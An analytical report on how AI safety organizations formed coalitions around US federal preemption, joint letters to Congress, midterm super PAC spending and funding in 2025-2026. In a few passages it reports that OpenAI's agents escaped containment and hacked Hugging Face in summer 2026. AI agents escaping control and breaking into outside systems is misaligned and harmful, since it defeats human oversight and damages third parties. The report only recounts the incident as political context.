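On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would turn the provision into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that courts or agencies might still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Trahan had moved to the position of the June letter, which suggests the coalition had some influence. But by then Democrats had won the House, so she needed Obernolte's support less, and serious AI incidents over the summer had made strong state laws easier to defend. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

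### Twenty organizations write to the Senate

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. More letters followed in September. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 9 that more than two dozen groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework.

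A week later 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders. The text, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, gives three minimum requirements for any federal law:

- the government, and not AI companies, sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI;
- independent evaluators examine advanced models and how companies develop them, and companies can't opt out;
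- federal rules are a floor, and states may go further.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project, the Alliance for Secure AI, and the research group FAR.AI all signed. So did Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Common Sense Media, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family. Individual signers included Bores, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project.

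This group was much smaller than the one that opposed preemption in November 2025, but it agreed on more. All the signers endorsed the view that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The letter from ten months earlier had mentioned such risks in only part of one sentence. The new letter also said what a federal law should contain, while most of the earlier ones had mainly asked Congress not to act.

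Other groups soon made similar demands. On September 24, 23 states called on Congress to regulate AI (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). Design It For Us, a youth group that had signed the letter, began its own petition, *Tell Congress*, which asks for safety standards, embedded auditors and the power to block dangerous models. It also asks that states remain free to go further.

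Thirteen days after the letter, President Trump signed the White House accord with six companies and described his approach as corporate "self-policing". The companies promised audits, but no law requires them to keep that promise, which is what the 20 organizations had complained about.

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, only partly meets the letter's requirements. Independent evaluators would assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By early December, the Senate had passed no bill that met the letter's requirements.

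### The midterm campaign

Several advocates of regulation also entered electoral politics, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs pool donors' money rather than organizations' staff or supporters, so they are not coalitions in the sense used here. In 2026, though, their leaders and goals overlapped with those of the groups writing letters.

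The main industry-backed committee was Leading the Future. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). On the other side was Public First, co-founded by Brad Carson, a former congressman and the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic paid for part of Public First's work.

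Their most expensive fight was over Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Calvin argued that the attacks had helped him, because he was polling in the single digits before they began and came within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His rival Micah Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the industry's money did little to put an opponent of regulation in the seat.

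NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results in November:

| Group | Spent | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Public First's winners included Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, whom NDTV Profit describes as an architect of that state's AI law.

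Progressive groups organized separately. Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC, announced in October that it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and one Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Action, an advocacy group, warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). It later released a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said that money from super PACs linked to AI companies would make them less likely to support a candidate (Common Dreams, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*). Guardrails Action had an interest in that result, and people often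 tell pollsters they dislike a source of money without changing their vote.

Democrats won large majorities in both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It is unclear how much AI affected the result. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor, but more people named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that local campaigns against data centers have mostly been about noise, utility bills and the environment. Voters who oppose a data center may therefore have no opinion about catastrophic risk.

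### After the election

Two days after the vote, more than 50 groups wrote to the Senate and House Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, about who should chair the congressional committees that deal with AI. Demand Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and The Tech Oversight Project led the letter. The groups asked that chairs support binding rules, refuse to override stronger state laws, and take no money from the industry's super PACs. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the letter singled out Leading the Future. If the groups applied the last condition to all political committees with industry money, it would also cover candidates supported by Public First, whose co-founder heads one of the four lead organizations.

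Jeffries and Schumer had not publicly replied when Bolden wrote. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1. His spokeswoman has promised "comprehensive legislation", but Democrats were still arguing over whether to create a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

On November 12, the Alliance for Secure AI joined Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative, which works on children's online safety, in a lawsuit in San Francisco asking the court to stop five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, from developing and releasing new AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by building systems the companies themselves describe as potentially catastrophic. The court has not yet ruled on the suit, which Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big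 Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* calls a landmark. The demand is far closer to the 2023 pause letter than to the September letter to the Senate, and only one of the AI safety organizations that signed the September letter is a plaintiff.

On November 22 the National Governors Association called for a national framework in which the federal government oversees national risks and states keep their power to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly after incidents.

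These efforts have not yet produced a formal alliance of AI safety organizations. In May 2026 the groups that wrote to Trahan described themselves as a coalition that had worked against preemption for the past year, and some of the same organizations have led successive letters. But nothing in the letters indicates shared staff, a budget, or rules for admitting members and settling disputes, all of which the landmine campaign eventually had. Guardrails Action has an executive director, but it is a single organization, not an alliance. Public First raises and spends money for candidates.

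The groups have managed without such rules so far because opposing preemption required them to agree only on what Congress should not do. Trahan's proposal for a federal floor will be harder to agree on. If it satisfies the groups that mainly wanted to protect state laws, the AI safety organizations will have to decide whether its audits and incident reports are strong enough to support. She has not yet released the full text.

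## Which of the conditions hold among AI safety organizations?

We can look for signs of the four conditions in the joint letters, bills and campaigns of AI safety organizations. If threats bring rivals together, joint action should follow soon after a danger appears, and a danger to several movements should attract groups from each. If ideological distance matters, organizations that disagree should seldom join the same campaign. If resources are plentiful, budgets should be growing. Brokers would be the few groups or people who repeatedly appear with different partners.

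The studies closest to this question examine academic researchers, and none tests these conditions on campaign groups. Most of the evidence therefore comes from lists of signatures and funders. A shared signature is weak evidence of cooperation, and many of the 255 organizations that wrote to Congress in November 2025 have probably had no other contact with each other.

### Preemption and the incidents of summer 2026

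Before the House passed its moratorium in May 2025, AI safety organizations worked with other groups mainly by co-sponsoring California bills, with three sponsors per bill. Joint letters with many more signers followed, usually soon after a new preemption proposal. The Tech Oversight Project and its partners wrote to Representative Trahan on May 21, 2026, eight days after the earliest news report they cite about her talks with Obernolte. Trahan and Obernolte published a draft in early June, and more than 130 groups objected within about two weeks.

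The AI incidents of 2026 led to a slower and smaller response. On September 16, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 20 organizations wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards. They had to agree on what to ask for, which usually takes longer than agreeing to oppose a bill.

The three letters with full lists of signers also attracted different kinds of groups. The counts of unions and AI safety organizations are minimums, because some names are hard to classify.

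| Letter | Main request | Organizations | Unions | AI safety organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Keep preemption out of the defense bill | 255 | 19 | 2 |
| May 2026 | Walk away from preemption talks | 47 | 1 | 2 |
| September 2026 | Set binding federal safety standards | 20 | 0 | 6 |

The preemption fight fits well with Van Dyke's finding that threats to several constituencies are associated with cross-movement coalitions. The unions that signed in November included the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than a dozen children's safety groups signed too. Each group could point to something it stood to lose. The letter to Trahan, for instance, cited a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography and state "Kids Code" laws on the design of online services.

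Far fewer conservative advocacy groups signed these letters, even though Republican governors and state legislators had opposed the 2025 moratorium. The clearest examples are the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group formerly called Morality in Media, which signed in May, and the Institute for Family Studies, which signed in September.

No union signed the September letter, although an AI system that escapes human control would in principle threaten everyone. A union may have less reason to act on a danger to everyone than on a danger to its members' wages or to a law it helped pass. But signers also had to endorse a statement that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks", which some of the earlier partners may not believe, and the organizers may have invited fewer groups.

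We can't separate the two threats by date either, because the threat of preemption continued after the incidents began. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Federal Trade Commission voted on July 1 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23, and one of the September letter's three requirements was that states keep the right to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers cited whistleblowers' accounts as well as the incidents.

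The incidents may have helped the groups not only as a threat but also as an opportunity, by making senators more willing to listen. A clearer opportunity came in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance her bill without Obernolte. Her new version would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

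Advocates have responded to this opening jointly, in the letter about committee chairs, and separately. The Tech Oversight Project asked Democrats for hearings with technology executives and for laws on social media, AI and data centers. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, published a plan that would let the government stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. These requests are compatible, but a new majority has limited time, so groups may begin to compete over which comes first.

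### Two research communities

AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers both worry about what AI companies are doing, but they have different origins and priorities. Safety researchers concentrate on preventing catastrophes and making powerful systems controllable, while ethics researchers study harms that people already experience, such as discrimination by automated systems and loss of privacy.

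Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set, which left a network of 4,564 people. In this network, 83.1 percent of ties were between people in the same field. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure for two groups of similar size would be about half.

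This shows that the communities are separate, not that they are hostile. Researchers in any specialty write mostly with people from their own laboratory. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomized versions of itself, which can't show whether safety and ethics are further apart than, say, computer vision and robotics. They also classified 51 percent of the authors in the network as neither purely safety nor purely ethics, which is some evidence against two closed camps. But a single keyword from the other field's list was enough for a paper to count as mixed, so some of those authors may have had little to do with the other community.

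A small number of people seem to link the fields, but prolific authors lie on most of the paths in any network of this kind. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the figure was still 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a gap. It found that 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 percent Roytburg and Miller expected if the labels didn't matter.

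Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at whether papers in each field discuss the other. Their 3,555 papers come from the two main AI ethics conferences, an earlier collection of safety papers, and the output of 35 safety laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores sorted the papers into four groups:

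| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 95.4 percent |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: uses some of its ideas without discussing disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging: discusses disagreements and looks for common ground | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: rejects its framing | 32 |

Only 1.48 percent of ethics papers were confrontational, though that was more than four times the rate among safety papers. Safety papers more often combined ideas from both fields. "Disengagement" is a strong word for what this method detects, since a paper about a neural network's internal circuits may ignore ethics research only because its topic is narrow. Open hostility may be more common in newspaper articles and on social media, which the study did not cover.

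AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other most often over which values an AI system should follow. About 31 percent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. Researchers in both fields also worry about weak governance of AI, though ethics researchers see governance mainly as a way to assign responsibility for harm, and safety researchers see it as a way to make systems reliable. Campaigners for clean food cooperated even though their reasons differed more than these do.

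Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether the communities themselves can or should be brought closer, which they think requires fieldwork to answer. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) made a small start in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveying 93 researchers and interviewing 17. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less often than others did, and they tended to value research with human subjects less. Because the team recruited mainly through a conference meant for both communities, its sample probably overrepresents researchers willing to work across the divide.

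### The critics' case

Some critics think the disagreement is about whom AI safety is meant to protect. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, draws on a 2024 article by computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru and Torres traced the AI safety movement to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, which they regard as a second wave of the eugenics tradition. In their account, the movement's leaders hope superhuman machines will bring utopia but also fear apocalypse, and this fear gives them a reason to try to build such machines first.

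Silva and Oduro also draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he were all of humanity. They argue that a field with this assumption will call a danger to everyone a catastrophe but call racism "bias", however many people it kills.

They tested this on 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 percent of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the researchers usually classified work on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge the problem, so they also examined the words that papers used for racial harm, regardless of field. Of 254 papers that focused on race, three described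 the harm in the language of safety. Few ethics papers named Black communities either (77 of 4,226).

The critics also make a practical argument that attention and money spent on unlikely future disasters can't be used to help people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

### How the safety side replies

One reply is to rank the risks. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that other problems cease to matter if everyone is dead, and Geoffrey Hinton, who called the possible replacement of humans a more serious threat than discrimination. Such replies support the critics' description of the movement and are unlikely to win their cooperation.

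Others in AI safety deny that people have to choose. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in 2023, its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote that societies can manage several risks at once. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found some evidence for this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but little evidence about foundations, which have fixed budgets, or legislators, who have limited time.

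The safety side can also object that the history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Some ethics papers have argued that people who fear losing control of AI credit it with abilities it doesn't have. That argument was easier to make before the summer of 2026, when agents escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. But critics can still reply that the safety field's research doesn't match its public warnings. In Silva and Oduro's count, only 28 safety papers were mainly about subjects like deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, though the count leaves out the preprints and company reports where much of this work appears.

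Roytburg and Miller also describe a scoping argument, in which safety researchers object that calls for "justice" give an engineer too little to build. This would be less of a problem for a campaign coalition, because the same section of a law can require audits for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

These studies concern researchers, and the campaign groups' record looks different. Three organizations close to the critics signed the November 2025 letter against preemption: Data & Society, the AI Now Institute, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Two AI safety organizations, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, also signed. The two sides can therefore support the same demand, or are at least willing to appear on the same list of 255 names. None of the three institutes signed the May or September letters. We don't know whether anyone asked them,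 but the existential claim in the September letter would have been hard for them to accept.

### Who pays for AI safety

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly, and most of it comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and their estimated giving.

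| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |

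Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72 percent of the 2025 total of $566 million, and for 54 percent of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These shares are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to each other, and because Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Some of the 13 listed funders also share donors, which makes the field less diverse. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the rest. Both men also contributed to another fund on the list, Lightcone Commons.

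*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that funding concentration depends on how much grantees rely on a funder as well as on the number of funders. It puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at ten or more times that of almost any other funder. An organization that lost Coefficient's support would have trouble replacing it. Zald and McCarthy expected conflict where groups compete for a few institutional donors and can see who wins. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both publish their grants, so rivals can see who receives them.

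New donors may reduce this dependence, but much of their wealth comes from AI companies. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. A 10 percent annual payout would be around $37 billion. If AI companies lost value, many safety organizations could lose funding at once. Groups may also split over whether to take such money. The Astralis Foundation already refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees.

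Political money also arrived in 2026, and Public First spent about as much on the midterms as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its whole main round. Some of that money came from Anthropic, a company the groups want Congress to regulate. The organizations that wrote to Trahan in May claimed that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, was spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on the elections. That was probably too high, since the total reported in November was far lower.

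There is less sign that funders pay groups to cooperate. Manifund's bulletin lists a Survival and Flourishing Fund prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI laboratories that inspect one another's security, but no similar prize for advocacy groups that campaign together. In September, Coefficient Giving began looking for people to found new AI safety organizations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. That could fill gaps in the field, but it will also add competitors, as outside funding did among African American organizations in Minkoff's study. A foundation may still be paying for joint campaigns through an ordinary grant to one of the partners.

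The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also asked organizations in the field to comment on one another. In 2026 it consulted a panel of nine outside organizations about 30 to 35 disputed grants. It has named four of them: the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR.AI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation. The panel has no veto, and the fund has said its earlier statements wrongly implied otherwise. Even so, a group has reason to distrust a possible partner that it suspects of speaking against its grant.

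The main recorded joint actions are letters, which cost almost nothing to sign, so money can't explain much about who signed them. Money would matter more for a lasting coalition with its own staff, which the field could easily afford now. Ten people at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, about a tenth of a percent of the giving expected in 2026. But much of that giving goes to research and training, and charities can spend only a limited part of their budgets on lobbying.

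### The same names on different letters

A broker in this field would be an organization that keeps working with different partners. One way to look for brokers is to compare the signers of the November 2025, May 2026 and September 2026 letters. The overlap below is the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names on the lists, counting Demand Progress and its lobbying arm, Demand Progress Action, as one group. By this measure, a short list can't overlap much with a long one, so the last column gives the highest overlap possible if every signer of the shortest list had also signed the others.

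| Letters | Shared names | All names | Overlap | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 and May 2026 | 7 | 60 | 12 percent | 43 percent |
| September 2026 and November 2025 | 11 | 264 | 4 percent | 8 percent |
| May 2026 and November 2025 | 28 | 274 | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| All three | 6 | 282 | 2 percent | 8 percent |

Of the 20 organizations that signed in September, 11 had also signed in November, as had 28 of the 47 that signed in May. The six organizations that signed all three letters were Demand Progress, Design It For Us, Economic Security Project Action, Encode AI, Public Citizen and The Tech Oversight Project, of which only Encode is an AI safety organization. The Future of Life Institute signed in May and September, and the Alliance for Secure AI signed in November and September.

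These six are the best candidates for brokers, but the lists would still overlap without them. The May and November letters would share 22 names, the September and November letters five, and the May and September letters only one, the Future of Life Institute. The six may also appear repeatedly only because they are on every organizer's mailing list.

Other records show stronger ties. Demand Progress convened the November letter, The Tech Oversight Project was listed first on the May letter, and both joined Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation in leading the letter about committee chairs after the 2026 election. Leading a letter usually means drafting it and recruiting others, so these four have almost certainly worked together. The California bills also tie Encode to Economic Security Project Action's California branch and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. These ties link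 AI safety organizations to groups that work on economic policy and children's safety. The lists show no similar link to the AI ethics institutes.

Eight of the September signers had signed neither of the other letters. Three of these were AI safety organizations (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and FAR.AI), half of the six that signed in September. The incidents, or the change of subject, seem to have brought in more of the AI safety field than of other movements.

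### Who was missing

PauseAI and ControlAI signed none of the three letters. PauseAI organizes protests for a halt to the training of the most powerful models, and ControlAI campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Both are among the best-known groups campaigning publicly on AI risk. The letters don't show whether the organizers invited them, and any reasons the two groups had for not signing are unknown.

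Disagreement over the goal is probably not the only reason the two groups were absent from the September letter. They may have found its requests too weak, since safety standards and audits would allow the development of stronger systems to continue, which both groups oppose. But the requests were presented as a minimum, so supporters of a ban could accept them. Malo Bourgon signed as an individual, and his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wants development to stop. The Future of Life Institute signed too, after organizing the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The organizers may also have worried that a group known for protests would put off Republican senators, or the absent groups may have preferred to keep their own message distinct.

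Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, which had signed in both November and May, also did not sign the September letter. Neither did Consumer Federation of America, another earlier partner.

The judgments below apply to AI safety organizations as of early December 2026. "Present" means that the condition holds, whether or not it caused any of the joint action.

| Condition | Judgment | Main evidence | Main doubt |
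|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Present | Letters followed preemption proposals within weeks and included unions and child safety groups | The AI incidents drew fewer outside groups, and preemption continued at the same time |
| Political opportunity | Present | Democratic majorities in Congress and a bill that would protect stronger state laws | It is too recent to show whether it unites or divides the groups |
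| Ideological closeness | Partly present | Twenty varied organizations agreed on three requirements for a federal law | Safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, and supporters of a halt were mostly absent |
| Plentiful resources | Present | Expected giving more than tripled between 2025 and 2026 | One funder supplies about half, and much of the money goes to research |
| Funding for joint work | Unknown | No program for joint campaigns appears in Manifund's bulletin | Ordinary grants may pay for it |
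| Brokers to consumer, youth and child safety groups | Partly present | Encode AI signed all three letters and helped to lead others | Signatures say little about trust between the groups |
| Brokers to AI ethics organizations | Unknown | Three ethics institutes signed one letter with AI safety groups | No shared staff or repeated joint work appears in these records |
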